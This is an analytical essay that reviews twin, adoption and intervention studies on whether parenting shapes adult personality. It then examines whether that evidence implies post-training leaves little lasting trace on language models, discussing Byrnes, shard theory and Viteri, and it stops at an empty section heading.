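In 2006 Harris explained that she had not fully believed her claim when she first made it. She had taken the extreme position "for the sake of scientific clarity" and expected psychologists to force her to concede some modest effects. She was astonished that they had not. By then she was treating the lack of a refutation as support for the claim, but failing to refute a null hypothesis does not support it. In emails that Econlib published in 2009, she said that shared environment had virtually no effect on personality but a small one on other outcomes, including IQ. Ten years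 earlier she had said that parents' child-rearing had no long-term effect on intelligence either.

### How the claim about peers has fared

Few of Harris's critics deny that children influence one another. One reply to her (Prospect, 2007) cited a six-year-old who intended to stop eating brown bread because all his friends preferred white. It is harder to tell whether this influence shapes adult personality. Harris said in 1999 that the evidence against parental influence was solid but that her own theory of personality was largely untested.

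Much of the research on peers has the same flaw that Harris found in research on parents. Steinberg and other critics pointed out that children choose friends who resemble them, so similarity between friends shows little about whether they influence each other. Harris agreed and called most of these studies uninterpretable. She relied on a few that avoided this problem.

In the Robbers Cave experiment, researchers divided 22 similar boys arbitrarily into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. The Rattlers came to see themselves as tough and manly, the Eagles saw themselves as pure and religious, and the groups soon became hostile to each other. The experiment shows that groups can create norms quickly, but not that those norms last. Harris's own principle implies that the boys would not have carried what they learned there into other settings.

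Thomas Kindermann followed schoolchildren who moved between cliques during a school year. When children moved from a clique that worked hard to one that did not, or the reverse, their attitudes toward schoolwork shifted to match. Harris argued that the children's IQs and their parents' attitudes were unlikely to have changed in that time. But a child who is losing interest in school may look for friends who have already lost it, and Harris had rejected studies of parenting that left the same kind of doubt about cause and effect.

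The evidence is better for delinquency. Siblings who are close in age and spend a lot of time together are more likely to be alike in whether they break the law. Other researchers found that treating antisocial young people in groups could make them more antisocial, as Harris expected. The evidence is stronger still for accents, but accents differ from personality traits in a way that weakens the analogy. Children who speak differently from everyone around them have a practical reason to change and an obvious standard to meet. There is no comparable standard for how anxious or curious to be, and differences in these traits persist within every group.

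Twin studies also limit how large an effect peer groups could have on personality. Harris noted that identical twins who grow up together usually belong to the same peer group, while twins raised apart normally do not. If groups made their members much more alike in personality, twins raised together should be much more alike than those raised apart. But Tellegen and colleagues found almost no difference, which limits the effect of a shared peer group as much as that of a shared home. Harris can answer this objection only by attributing most of the peer group's effect to the roles and status that distinguish children within it.

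Harris had the least evidence for her claim that children's status among their peers shapes their adult personalities. Her best example was a 1957 study of boys who matured early or late. The late developers were smaller than their peers throughout childhood, which usually means lower status. By adulthood the two groups had almost the same average height, but the early developers were more dominant, relaxed and poised, and the late developers more impulsive and touchy. This fits her prediction, though genes that affect the timing of puberty might also affect personality. Harris said that the study badly needed replication, and that she had only anecdotes for the effects of typecasting.

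Harris told Lehrer (2009), in *Do Parents Matter?*, that her original theory explained well how children acquire their culture but poorly why their personalities differ. In her second book, *No Two Alike* (2006), she proposed three separate mental systems, one for relationships, one for socialization and one for status. The status system helps children find out what they are good at and compete on those terms. The competition turns out differently for each identical twin, which could in principle explain why their personalities differ. This is hard to test because a child's existing personality affects how other children respond, so twins with different roles may have had slightly different temperaments beforehand. Harris thought the best test would be to follow twins or other relatives within their peer groups for years, measuring status and personality repeatedly. When she proposed this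 in 2000, nobody had done it.

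## Direct tests of parenting: identical twins treated differently, parenting programmes and severe deprivation

Parents do not treat all their children alike. A father may be gentle with an anxious daughter and strict with her reckless brother. Any difference this makes between their personalities counts as nonshared environment, which accounts for about half of the variance in personality. Parents could therefore be shaping each child a great deal without making siblings more alike.

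### Parents who treat siblings differently

Avinun and Knafo (2013) combined 32 twin studies in which researchers analyzed the parenting each twin received as if it were a trait of that twin. Children's genes accounted for 23% of the variance in parenting, so parents respond to heritable features of the child. Shared environment accounted for 43% and nonshared environment for 34%, so parents are only partly consistent from one child to the next.

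The objection is weaker for the parts of parenting that are consistent across siblings. Parents differ in what they try to instil in all of their children, and in how patient or harsh they are with any child. Nearly all would like their children to be reliable rather than careless, and calm rather than anxious, even if they go about it differently with each one. A couple who are unusually good at this should do better than average with each of their children, and a couple who drink and lose their tempers should do worse. If these differences between parents had large effects on personality, siblings would be noticeably more alike than their genes predict.

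Avinun and Knafo's figures put a rough limit on how much parenting could affect personality through the nonshared environment. If a change of one standard deviation in parenting shifts a trait by b standard deviations, wherever the change comes from, then parenting contributes .43 × b² to the shared environment and .34 × b² to the nonshared environment. To explain 20% of the variance in personality through the nonshared environment, it would have to explain another 25% through the shared environment. The correlation of .04 between adoptive siblings suggests that the shared environment explains at most about 4%, which would limit the nonshared contribution to about 3%. Even a shared environment of 10% would raise that limit only to 8%. Some of the .34 is measurement error, so the real limits are lower.

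This calculation doesn't cover effects that depend on the child, as in the earlier example of strict and relaxed homes. It also leaves out favoritism. A boy may care less about how warm his mother is than about whether she is warmer to his brother. In that case, only the difference in her warmth toward them would matter, and its effect would be entirely nonshared.

Different treatment probably has to last for some time to leave a mark on adult personality. Hannigan, McAdams and colleagues (2016), in *Etiological Influences on Perceptions of Parenting*, asked parents and children in 6,417 British twin families about harsh or negative parenting when the twins were 9, 12 and 14. The parents' and children's answers correlated at about .45 at each age. The parenting that both sides agreed on was fairly stable, but this stability came from the children's genes and from influences common to the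 whole family. Parenting that only one side reported was mostly specific to one age. This makes it less likely that parents treat one twin differently for years for reasons unrelated to the twin's genes.

### Mothers' affection and identical twins

Identical twins who grow up together allow a more direct test. They share their genes, home and neighborhood, so if one gets more affection and later has a different personality, those shared factors can't explain the link. *Parenting in childhood predicts personality in early adulthood* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2025) used this design with the 2,232 British twins of the Environmental Risk (E-Risk) study. The twins come from 1,116 families across the full range of British neighborhoods, and 56% of the pairs are identical.

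When the twins were 5 and 10, interviewers asked each mother to talk for five minutes about each child. Raters who knew nothing else about the family scored the recordings for warmth, judging by the mother's tone, sympathy and enthusiasm, and for dissatisfaction. Wertz and colleagues give "she is my ray of sunshine" as an example of warmth and "I wish I had never had her" as one of dissatisfaction. They averaged the scores from both ages into a single measure of affection.

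When the twins were 18, a different interviewer visited each one, so nobody directly compared the two. The interviewers, who had not seen the earlier data, rated the twins on 27 adjectives, such as curious, diligent and rude. Each figure in the next table is the difference in a trait, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more affection.

| Trait at 18 | All twins as individuals | Within fraternal pairs | Within identical pairs | Margin for identical pairs |
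|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .23 | .20 | .10 | .01 to .19 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .17 | .13 | .04 to .22 |
| Extraversion | .12 | .11 | .06 | −.02 to .14 |
| Agreeableness | .18 | .10 | .13 | .03 to .23 |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | −.11 | −.03 | −.12 to .08 |

The first column mostly compares children from different families, as older research on parenting did, and there affection is associated with all five traits. Among identical twins, the associations with openness and conscientiousness are about half as large, the one with agreeableness falls by less, and those with extraversion and neuroticism are too small to distinguish from zero. A twin who got one standard deviation more affection than the other was on average .13 standard deviations more conscientious, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

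Genes and the home may not explain the whole drop from the first column, because comparing twins magnifies the effect of measurement error. Identical twins' affection scores correlate at .53, so 47% of the variance in affection lies within pairs. If 20% of the total variance is noise that is independent for each twin, noise makes up more than two fifths of the variance within pairs. That alone would reduce the figure for conscientiousness from .26 to about .19, and genes and the home would account for only the further drop to .13.

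In one of several checks on the identical pairs, Wertz and colleagues replaced the interviewers' ratings with those of people who knew the twins well, mostly mothers and co-twins. The figure rose to .23 for conscientiousness and .18 for agreeableness, but stayed at .10 for openness. The interviewers' ratings are better evidence, because a mother who preferred one twin in childhood may still describe that twin more kindly. Harris would expect a mother's influence to show up within the family and hardly at all elsewhere. The results only partly fit that prediction, although the interviewers also met the twins on home visits.

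About 21% of the children in the cohort had probably or definitely suffered physical or sexual maltreatment by the age of 12. When Wertz and colleagues excluded the 147 families with any evidence of it, the figure for conscientiousness hardly changed, at .12. The figure for openness also changed little, at .09, but with fewer pairs it was no longer statistically significant. Agreeableness fell by half, to .07, and lost significance too. Scarr's claim that only parenting outside the normal range matters may therefore be right about agreeableness, but it doesn't fit the result for conscientiousness.

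The results might also reflect the twins' current relations with their family, since most 18-year-olds are still close to their parents. However, adjusting for how much family support each twin reported at 18 made almost no difference.

These effects are small enough that an ordinary twin study would miss them. If affection shifts conscientiousness by .13 per standard deviation, it accounts for .13², or 1.7%, of the variance. Differences in affection between identical twins contribute 47% of that, or 0.8% of the variance, which a twin study would count as nonshared environment. The affection the twins have in common contributes the other 0.9%, but some of that would count as genetic, because parents respond to the twins' identical genes. This leaves less than 1% for shared environment, while the pooled twin studies have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Wertz and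 colleagues' result is therefore compatible with an estimate of zero for shared environment.

They conclude that programs to increase positive parenting could have small but lasting benefits for the whole population. That conclusion is less certain than the association, because the design can't distinguish the effect of getting more affection from the effect of getting more than the other twin. If only the second effect exists, a program that made every mother equally warmer to both her children would change nothing.

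### When the difference starts with the child

Another explanation is that the mother's affection is a response to the child. Suppose one identical twin is a little more curious and helpful than the other at age 5, and their mother enjoys that twin's company more and says so. If the twin is still more curious and helpful at 18, the mother's affection would predict personality without having affected it. This is a particular problem when affection is measured by how a mother describes her child, since an easy child gives her more good things to say.

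Identical twins could differ before their parents treat them differently, as other genetically identical animals can. *Nonshared environment: Real but random* (Plomin, 2024) describes experiments with the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning itself and needs no maternal care. Researchers kept each fish in its own tank under identical conditions. The fish differed in swimming speed on their first day, and these differences predicted their speed ten weeks later. Inbred mice also vary widely in behavior even though laboratories standardize their surroundings. If random variation in early development also makes human twins differ, parents would have real differences to respond to.

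To address this problem, Wertz and colleagues adjusted for the twins' behavioral and emotional problems at age 5, as reported by mothers and teachers. In identical pairs, the twin with more problems got less affection, as we would expect if mothers respond to their children. But the adjustment barely changed the results, which were .10 for openness, .12 for conscientiousness and .15 for agreeableness. The researchers had originally planned to adjust for early temperament, but switched to behavior problems because temperament didn't predict which twin got more affection.

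This adjustment makes the child's influence a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. A checklist of fighting, lying, crying and worrying is a poor measure of curiosity and diligence, which are the qualities the interviewers rated at 18. It also can't capture differences that emerged between 5 and 10. A difference that the checklist missed wouldn't need to be very large to matter. If it correlated at .36 with both the difference in affection and the difference in personality at 18, it would produce a correlation of about .13 (.36 × .36) between them, even if affection had no effect.

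In its favor, a correlation of .36 over 8 to 13 years would be high for a difference between young identical twins. In Briley and Tucker-Drob's data, nonshared influences were less durable at 15 than in later life, and they are probably less durable still in early childhood. But this also counts against a lasting effect of the mother's affection, which would itself be a nonshared influence from early childhood.

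### The gloomy prospect

Wertz and colleagues' result is about as large as earlier research would suggest. Turkheimer and Waldron reviewed 43 studies that related measured differences between siblings' environments to differences in how the siblings turned out. Turkheimer reported, in the article that set out his laws of behavior genetics, that the measured differences explained a median of less than 2% of the variance. By the calculation above, differences in affection between identical twins explain 0.8% of the variance in conscientiousness.

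In 1987, Plomin and Denise Daniels suggested looking for the causes of nonshared environment in things that parents, teachers and friends do differently to each sibling. They also mentioned a "gloomy prospect", that the important influences might be accidents, illnesses and other unsystematic events, which would be a dead end for research. Turkheimer concluded that this prospect is true in a broader sense, because the effect of any event on a child's development depends on everything that came before it. A bad-tempered father may change every child in the family, but in ways that nobody can predict and that follow no pattern.

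This interpretation doesn't support Harris and Scarr. If shared events have unsystematic effects, parents can matter a good deal to how a particular child turns out, even though no kind of parenting reliably produces a particular kind of adult. Turkheimer therefore said that researchers need not conclude that the family environment siblings share has no causal importance. But an effect that parents can't predict is of little use to them in deciding what to do.

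Plomin has since come to a similar view, at least for psychopathology, the subject of his 2024 article. He argues that researchers must show three things before attributing sibling differences to differential parenting: that parents treat the siblings differently, that the differences in treatment correlate with differences in outcomes, and that the correlation remains after controlling for genes. Many candidate influences fail the second or third test.

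In the largest recent study he cites, researchers followed 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. They combined parents' ratings of many aspects of the twins' surroundings in preschool, childhood and adolescence. These ratings predicted only 0.2% of the nonshared variance in the behavior problems the twins themselves reported at 21.

Plomin also notes that studies passing the third test usually rely on one person, typically a parent, to rate both the parenting and the child at the same time, and that the effects disappear across raters and over time. One of his examples of the same-rater problem is a German twin study by Nikstat and Riemann (2022), *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment*, which covers 1,327 pairs of identical twins in three groups, aged about 5, 11 and 17. Parents reported treating the twins much more alike than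 the twins reported being treated, and the two sets of reports correlated at only .11 to .39. This may be because one parent answers for both twins and expects to treat them equally, whereas two children may experience the same parenting differently.

All eight earlier studies of identical twins that Nikstat and Riemann reviewed found that the twin who got more negative parenting tended to have more emotional or behavioral problems. The correlations were mostly low, and fewer of the studies linked more positive parenting to fewer problems. *Parental Differential Warmth, Hostility, and Sibling Differences in Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior Problems* (Eradus, Leijten and colleagues) reports the same kind of association among siblings in general, but ordinary siblings also differ genetically. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* (Jami, Hammerschlag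 and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies published since 2014 that separated genetic from environmental transmission. It still found environmental links between some parental characteristics and children's outcomes, including personality, after accounting for genes.

Wertz and colleagues avoided both problems that Plomin describes, because strangers rated the twins' personalities eight years after the second measurement of affection. They present their result as evidence against the gloomy prospect, at least the version in which nonshared influences are entirely random. They accept that any one influence explains very little, and compare this to genetics, where each variant has a tiny effect but all of them together have a large one. After Briley and Tucker-Drob corrected for measurement error, nonshared environment still accounted for at least 31% of the variance in personality. About 40 independent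 influences, each with as large an effect as differences in a mother's affection, would be needed to explain 31%.

The main disagreement is over whether many small influences add up in this way. Genetic effects are mostly additive, which is why polygenic scores work, but Plomin sees no reason to expect the same of environmental effects. Turkheimer predicted that researchers would keep finding small associations that change unpredictably between studies. Wertz and colleagues registered most of their analysis in advance, which makes a chance result less likely, but their evidence comes from a single cohort. Finding associations with the same three traits, and not the other two, in a second cohort would count against Turkheimer's prediction.

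### Parenting programs and fade-out

In a randomized trial of a parenting program, chance decides which parents get help, so the children's temperaments and genes can't explain a difference between the groups. According to Wertz and colleagues, trials have found that such programs improve some personality traits in children, such as conscientiousness. The economists James Heckman and Stefano Mosso have argued that these gains last, but few programs have followed children into adulthood.

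There is reason for doubt because the effects of interventions often shrink or disappear over time, which is known as fade-out. Programs that change parenting can reduce children's anxiety and low mood, which are closely related to neuroticism, but the evidence on whether the benefit lasts is more mixed. If it fades, that could explain why Wertz and colleagues did not find an effect on neuroticism at 18.

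We should expect some fade-out because of how personality develops. In Briley and Tucker-Drob's data, nonshared influences on personality at 15 correlated at .52 with those about five and a half years later, after correction for measurement error. If a program's benefit behaved like a typical nonshared influence, a gain of .30 standard deviations at 15 would shrink to about .16 by age 20 or 21. Gains made at 5 would probably shrink faster. But the correlation is an average, and it could combine influences that last permanently with others that vanish within months.

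A gain can also fade because other children catch up. Suppose a program teaches parents to help their four-year-olds sit still and finish things, and the other children learn to do the same at school two years later. The groups would no longer differ, even though the program had worked and the children in it might have lost nothing. This would be evidence that children eventually learn these skills in ordinary surroundings, as Scarr argued, but not that parents are unable to influence them.

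Harris saw the intervention studies as support for her view that what children learn at home doesn't carry over to other settings. If she was right, a program could achieve all its goals without changing scores on a personality questionnaire, even on the day it ended. To distinguish this from an effect that fades, researchers need to measure behavior outside the home soon after the program ends. The observer must not know which families took part, and shouldn't be a parent, because parents who have just finished a course may be inclined to see an improvement.

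Trials are unlikely to detect effects as small as those in the E-Risk study. If a program raised mothers' affection by half a standard deviation, and affection influenced conscientiousness as strongly as the comparison of identical twins suggests, the children would become about .065 standard deviations more conscientious, even if the effect didn't fade. A trial would need about 3,700 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. A trial with a few hundred families that finds no effect in adulthood therefore rules out a large effect of the program, but not a small one.

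### Children from Romanian institutions

The clearest evidence that early care can have lasting effects comes from children who received almost none. Under Romania's communist government, many infants grew up in institutions in extreme deprivation. After the government fell in 1989, families in other countries adopted some of them. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of these children adopted into British homes, and 52 children adopted within Britain before they were six months old.

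The Romanian children had typically entered the institutions in the first few months of life and stayed for between 1 and 43 months, averaging 12.5 months, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*. As *Do natural experiments have an important future in the study of mental disorders?* explains, virtually no children left before the government fell. The length of a child's stay therefore depended largely on the child's age when the institutions opened up, rather than simply on whether anyone had wanted the child. Although the children were not randomly assigned to shorter or longer stays, this removes most of the usual reasons for suspecting that their own problems caused their treatment.

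Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer recovered to some extent, but many had problems that persisted into adulthood, including autistic-type symptoms, inattention and overactivity, emotional problems, and disinhibited social engagement (indiscriminate friendliness with strangers). There was no lasting cognitive impairment. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, 26 of the 101 children who had spent more than six months in institutions had shown marked autistic features in childhood.

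The researchers assessed 164 of the adoptees again in their early twenties, and *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant of adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* found no sign that those who had dropped out differed from those who stayed. Around twenty years in relatively advantaged British homes had therefore not been enough to undo the effects of deprivation in the first year or two of life.

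The Bucharest Early Intervention Project was a randomized trial of foster care. In 2001, researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from all six institutions for young children in Bucharest, leaving out those who were about to be adopted or had serious medical conditions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the researchers drew names from a hat to place half of the children with foster families they had found and trained. The other half stayed in institutional care. At the start, the groups did not differ significantly in age, developmental level, height, weight or head circumference. For comparison, the researchers also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

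*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents with a History of Early Psychosocial Deprivation* reports that children who had gone to foster families were less irritable as adolescents than those who had stayed in institutional care. The children were assigned by lottery, so genes and early temperament can't easily explain the difference. Irritability is also closer to an ordinary personality trait than most of the outcomes in the British study, since touchiness is part of neuroticism.

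The trial probably understates the benefit of a family. The researchers had a policy of not interfering, so children in the institutional group could move to adoptive parents, their birth families or the government foster care that later became available. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents with a History of Institutional Care* notes that some children in the foster care group lost their original placements. By adolescence the groups differed partly in when children got a family, not whether they did. With 68 children in each group, the trial also had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about half a standard deviation or larger.

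Neither study tests parenting as most people understand it. The children in the institutions lacked much more than affectionate parents, including stimulation and stable contact with any adult, and the studies can't show which of these caused the harm. Most of the outcomes are symptoms rather than Big Five scores. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to milder and more common forms of deprivation, as *Do natural experiments have an important future in the study of mental disorders?* acknowledges. Children who left within six months did about as well as other adoptees, which suggests that the findings may not apply.

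### Severe harm and small variance shares

Lasting harm of this kind is compatible with a shared environment of about zero in ordinary families, because a rare cause accounts for little variance even if its effect is large. Suppose severe deprivation raises scores on a scale of problems by one standard deviation. That would account for about a fifth of the variance among the 217 adoptees in the British study, 101 of whom had spent more than six months in an institution. In a country where one child in a thousand grows up in such conditions, the same effect would account for about 0.1% of the variance, and no twin study could detect it. An effect twice as large would account for only 0.4%. Twin and adoption studies also include hardly any such children, so their estimates would be the same whether severe deprivation did great harm or none.

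Children may also need a certain minimum of attention and stability, beyond which more makes little difference. Depriving them of that minimum would then do great damage, but most differences between homes would have little effect. The six-month threshold among the Romanian adoptees is consistent with this, as is Scarr's view of the normal range. Wertz and colleagues' result for conscientiousness suggests that care still has some effect above the minimum, unless the child's influence on the mother explains the result.

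Maltreatment within families is a harder case, because it is much more common than deprivation in orphanages like those in Romania. Plomin cites a meta-analysis of studies with stronger causal designs in which childhood maltreatment accounted for about 2% of the variance in mental health problems. This association is small as a share of variance, as Plomin says. But if maltreatment is as common as it was in the E-Risk cohort, where it affected about one child in five, then maltreated children's mental health scores are on average about a third of a standard deviation worse than other children's. Some of that effect would count as nonshared environment, because parents may mistreat one child more than another.

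## What the inference to language models assumes

People compare post-training to upbringing partly because both come second. A child has its genes before anyone starts to raise it, and a developer finishes pretraining before teaching the model to act as an assistant. Written out in steps, the inference is:

1. Pretraining is to a language model what genes are to a child.
2. Post-training is to the model what parenting is to the child.
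3. Parenting leaves little lasting trace on adult personality.
4. Therefore post-training leaves little lasting trace on the model.

On the human evidence, parenting leaves little trace only in the sense that differences between ordinary families account for little of the variance in adult personality. Extreme deprivation can do lasting damage, and the home clearly affects schooling. The inference to language models therefore works only if "little trace" means the same thing for models, and if pretraining and post-training correspond to genes and parenting.

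### Who has compared AI training with human development

Several writers accept parts of this argument, but none of those discussed below makes all of it. Jafari, in *Raising AI*, states the correspondence most explicitly, pairing inherited tendencies with pretraining, parents and school with instruction tuning and RLHF, and laws and institutions with controls on a deployed model, such as permissions and monitoring. But he thinks family and school shape children a good deal, and concludes that AI safety needs work at all three levels.

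Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory holds that people are born with fairly simple reward circuits and learn their values during life as those circuits reinforce some ways of thinking and acting. In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) called this a relatively "Blank Slate" theory and argued that it conflicts with the evidence that values are heritable. He worried that people trying to align AI with human values would start from a mistaken account of those values.

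Shard theory's proponents replied that their rough guess was that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. Their theory concerns how genes can influence values, and they don't think it predicts any particular heritability. They seem right about that, since heritability includes genetic effects that work through learning, as when genes make being with other people more rewarding. The exchange has no bearing on whether pretraining matters more than post-training.

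Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Heritability*, also works on AI safety. He comes closest to the inference's conclusion in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), where he calls RLHF "just a fine-tuning step" and says that most of a language model's behavioral inclinations come from pretraining. His reason is that a base model outputs whatever it predicts will come next, so it takes on the habits of the text directly. This argument doesn't depend on heritability. In the same essay he says he doesn't know what the evidence on human upbringing implies for the risk from AI, because the question is "a few steps removed".

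In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues in the other direction. He thinks that what an AI learns from matters more than how it is built, and that the job of researchers who want AI to be safe is "to be good parents".

### A large change that explains little variance

Even if the correspondence were perfect, post-training could explain a small share of the variance and still have a large effect. Suppose we score two base models, A and B, from 0 to 100 on some trait, then post-train each one separately with two recipes, X and Y. The numbers are invented.

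| | Before post-training | After recipe X | After recipe Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 20 | 70 | 72 |
| Base model B | 40 | 78 | 80 |
| Average | 30 | 74 | 76 |

The four finished models average 75. Those built on A average 71 and those built on B average 79, each 4 points from the overall average, so the base model contributes 4², or 16, to the variance. The recipes average 74 and 76, each 1 point away, so they contribute 1², or 1. The base model therefore explains 16/17 of the total variance, or 94%.

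Post-training raised the average from 30 to 75 and narrowed the gap between A and B from 20 points to 8. It accounts for only a small share of the variation among the finished models because X and Y do almost the same thing, much as nearly all families teach their children to speak. Someone who saw only the finished models might therefore conclude that post-training hardly matters.

Now replace Y with a recipe Z that takes A to 30 and B to 38. Models built on A then average 50 and those built on B average 58, so the base model still contributes 16 to the variance. Models trained with X average 74 and those trained with Z average 34, each 20 points from the overall mean, so the recipe contributes 400. The recipe now explains 400/416, or 96%, of the variance, although A and B still differ by 8 points.

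We could also keep X and Y and count "no post-training" as a third recipe.

| Recipes compared | Base model's share | Recipe's share |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 94% | 6% |
| X and Z | 4% | 96% |
| X, Y and no post-training | 7% | 91% |

The remaining 2% in the last row arises because post-training narrows the gap between A and B. Including the untrained base models is a bit like adding many children from the Romanian institutions to a twin study, which would raise the share the study attributes to care.

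These shares are all correct, but they are answers to different questions. A customer choosing between two assistants whose makers use similar post-training would want to know that the base model accounts for most of the difference. A developer deciding whether to post-train at all should care about the 45 points. The claim that post-training is shallow sounds like it is about the developer's question, but twin and adoption studies provide the kind of number the customer needs.

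Viteri's argument has a similar weakness. He notes that the most capable AI systems all use nearly the same architecture (the layout of the network), and he thinks architecture matters less than training. But if architecture hardly varies, it can't explain much of the difference between models, even if it strongly affects all of them. A better test would be to train networks with different architectures until they predict text equally well, then compare their behavior. Viteri expects that GPT-3 and an older type of network would then behave much alike, but he offers no experiment.

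### Pretraining as a kind of upbringing

A model pretrained only on Portuguese text will write Portuguese, much as a child learns the language spoken around it rather than inheriting one through its genes. Pretraining also supplies facts, manners, stories and political opinions from text that people wrote, so in these respects it resembles growing up in a culture.

The amount of detail in a language model's weights also makes them look more like what an adult has learned than what a newborn inherits. Byrnes guesses, in his reply to Miller, that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. He notes that people have only about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. No gene makes someone fond of a particular river or neighbor, although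 genes may affect why such things appeal. A language model's billions of weights hold detailed knowledge of particular rivers and writers.

Viteri counts the training data and the training procedure as nurture, and the hardware, the learning algorithm and the architecture as nature. On that division, pretraining and post-training are both nurture. The question is which of them has the more lasting effect, and twin studies can't show that for two parts of the environment.

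Byrnes objected to Viteri for a different reason. Viteri had imagined an AI with a loving family and other children to play with. Byrnes replied that a rock in a loving family just sits there, and that a chess program living in the same home as a child would wander around until it found a chessboard, then play against itself for ten years and learn nothing except chess. Children play with each other because their brains make play rewarding, so an AI would need suitable built-in motives before a childhood could affect it as it affects a person.

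A model that learns only by prediction has no such motives. Byrnes says that if a mother began "How are", the model would finish her question instead of answering it. It would also learn to ignore an internal hunger signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what other people will say. He also thinks pretraining on the internet is nothing like childhood. Viteri answered that developers could supply what is missing with little intervention, for example by letting a model act and then training it to predict what it observes next. He expected such a model to act in ways that make its surroundings more predictable. Another commenter objected that the easiest way to do that would be for the model to break its own sensors, and Byrnes agreed that models trained by prediction do not act as Viteri described.

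Pretraining therefore differs from childhood as well as from genes. In *Heritability*, Byrnes stresses that children choose whom to admire and what to copy, and that they often copy slightly older children rather than their parents. Developers choose what a base model imitates, and the model can't prefer another source, so pretraining lacks one of the main obstacles to parents' influence.

The argument still has some merit. Pretraining comes first, uses far more data than the later stages, and gives every assistant built on the same base model a common starting point. Post-training has to work with the abilities and habits that pretraining produced, just as parents have to work with a child's temperament.

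#### Which human trait to compare with

Adult personality may also be the wrong comparison. Developers mostly use post-training to change how a model responds to requests, what it refuses to do, what tone it takes and which opinions it will express. These seem closer to manners and affiliations than to personality traits such as extraversion.

In people, the family has more influence on affiliations and social values than on personality. *Heritability* cites studies in which the shared environment strongly affected religious affiliation and party identification, but not how liberal or conservative people were. Byrnes suggests that people pick up a party from the local culture of their childhood and then find a place within it that suits their temperament. The pooled twin studies likewise found a large shared-environment effect on social values but none on personality.

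Someone who calls post-training shallow may be thinking of deeper dispositions, such as whether a model is honest when nobody checks. These could be more like personality, but that has to be shown for models. It doesn't follow from the human figures, which vary so much between traits that the conclusion depends largely on which trait you pick.

### What parents can and cannot do

Parents can't reach into a child's brain. In an essay that Byrnes quotes, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose describe them as "poking and prodding at the human brain's learning algorithms from the outside". Post-training, by contrast, changes the weights themselves. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes this adjustment:

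change in weights = η × (R − b) × ∇ log p(answer)

R is the answer's score, b is the average score and η sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. The update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. RLHF uses more elaborate versions of the same idea.

Instruction tuning trains the model on an example that someone else supplies instead of on its own answer, and it replaces the score with a fixed positive number. The developer can strengthen an answer the model would have given only once in a million attempts, whereas with reinforcement learning alone the developer would have to wait for the model to produce it. Parents can also set an example, but the child has to want to copy it.

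Byrnes illustrates the parents' difficulty in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* with a child who enjoys defiant thoughts. He compares the parents' praise with the child's own enjoyment. The last column of the table extends his comparison to RLHF.

| | Parents' praise | The child's own enjoyment | Reward in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Behavior that the parents notice | The defiant thought itself | The answer that the model gives |
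| Whether it works as a reward | Sometimes, and it can put the child off | Always | Always, because the algorithm turns the score into a change in the weights |
| How often | A few times a day | Perhaps 3,000 times a day | For every scored answer |

Although RLHF does better than praise in two respects, both can reward the wrong behavior. A child may misbehave without getting caught and receive praise anyway. A wrong answer that looks right can get a high score, and the update then strengthens whatever produced it. Developers could therefore change a model's behavior a great deal without producing the disposition they wanted.

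The more important difference, shown in the middle column, is that a child has a strong inner source of reward that competes with the parents, while a language model in RLHF has only the reward that its developers define. In his reply to Miller, Byrnes said that parents lack access to their children's reward centers and innermost thoughts, whereas programmers can design an AI's reward function however they want.

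Post-training changes a model's weights directly, but anyone else who can train the model can change them again. How much post-training can change a model is therefore a separate question from whether the changes last.

### Why childhood learning might fade

Byrnes thinks parents' influence fades because people go on learning whatever their innate reward function favors in their current surroundings. Children learn one way of behaving with their parents and another with their friends, and as adults they learn what suits them in the wider world. He rejects the view he calls "learn-then-get-stuck", in which children learn patterns of behavior and then keep them for life. Because innate reward functions differ between people for genetic reasons, adult personalities are heritable even though people learn them.

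Byrnes also describes what would keep early habits from getting stuck. Over a lifetime people move, change jobs, fall in love and meet others who live differently, which he compares to shaking a jar. These changes lead people to try many ways of behaving, and they keep the ones that appeal to them, including some that their parents hid or discouraged.

His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites the heritability studies and the rapid spread of new norms and habits among adults, such as the acceptance of gay marriage in the United States and the use of cellphones. He also accepts exceptions, such as regional accents, which last a lifetime, and childhood phobias, which sometimes do.

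Byrnes's account fits the data on cognitive ability better than the data on personality. If people gradually settle into what their innate rewards favor, heritability should rise with age, and Byrnes told Miller that he finds such a rise unsurprising. Adoptive siblings stop resembling each other in cognitive ability as they grow up, but the heritability of personality did not rise with age in Briley and Tucker-Drob's data. Environmental influences on personality also became more durable with age. This could mean that experience has lasting effects more often than Byrnes thinks, or that adults live in more stable surroundings and so keep learning the same things.

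*Heritability* argues that parents can't affect whether people discover options like dishonesty or vanity, because by adulthood people have had some 200,000 hours in which to try them. But parents can affect whether a child ever comes across an unusual hobby or career. Byrnes's example is Churubusco, Indiana, where about one American in 100,000 lives. People who grow up there are far more likely than the average American to live there as adults. Early influence should therefore last longest where it introduces possibilities that later life would not have.

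#### What this would predict for models

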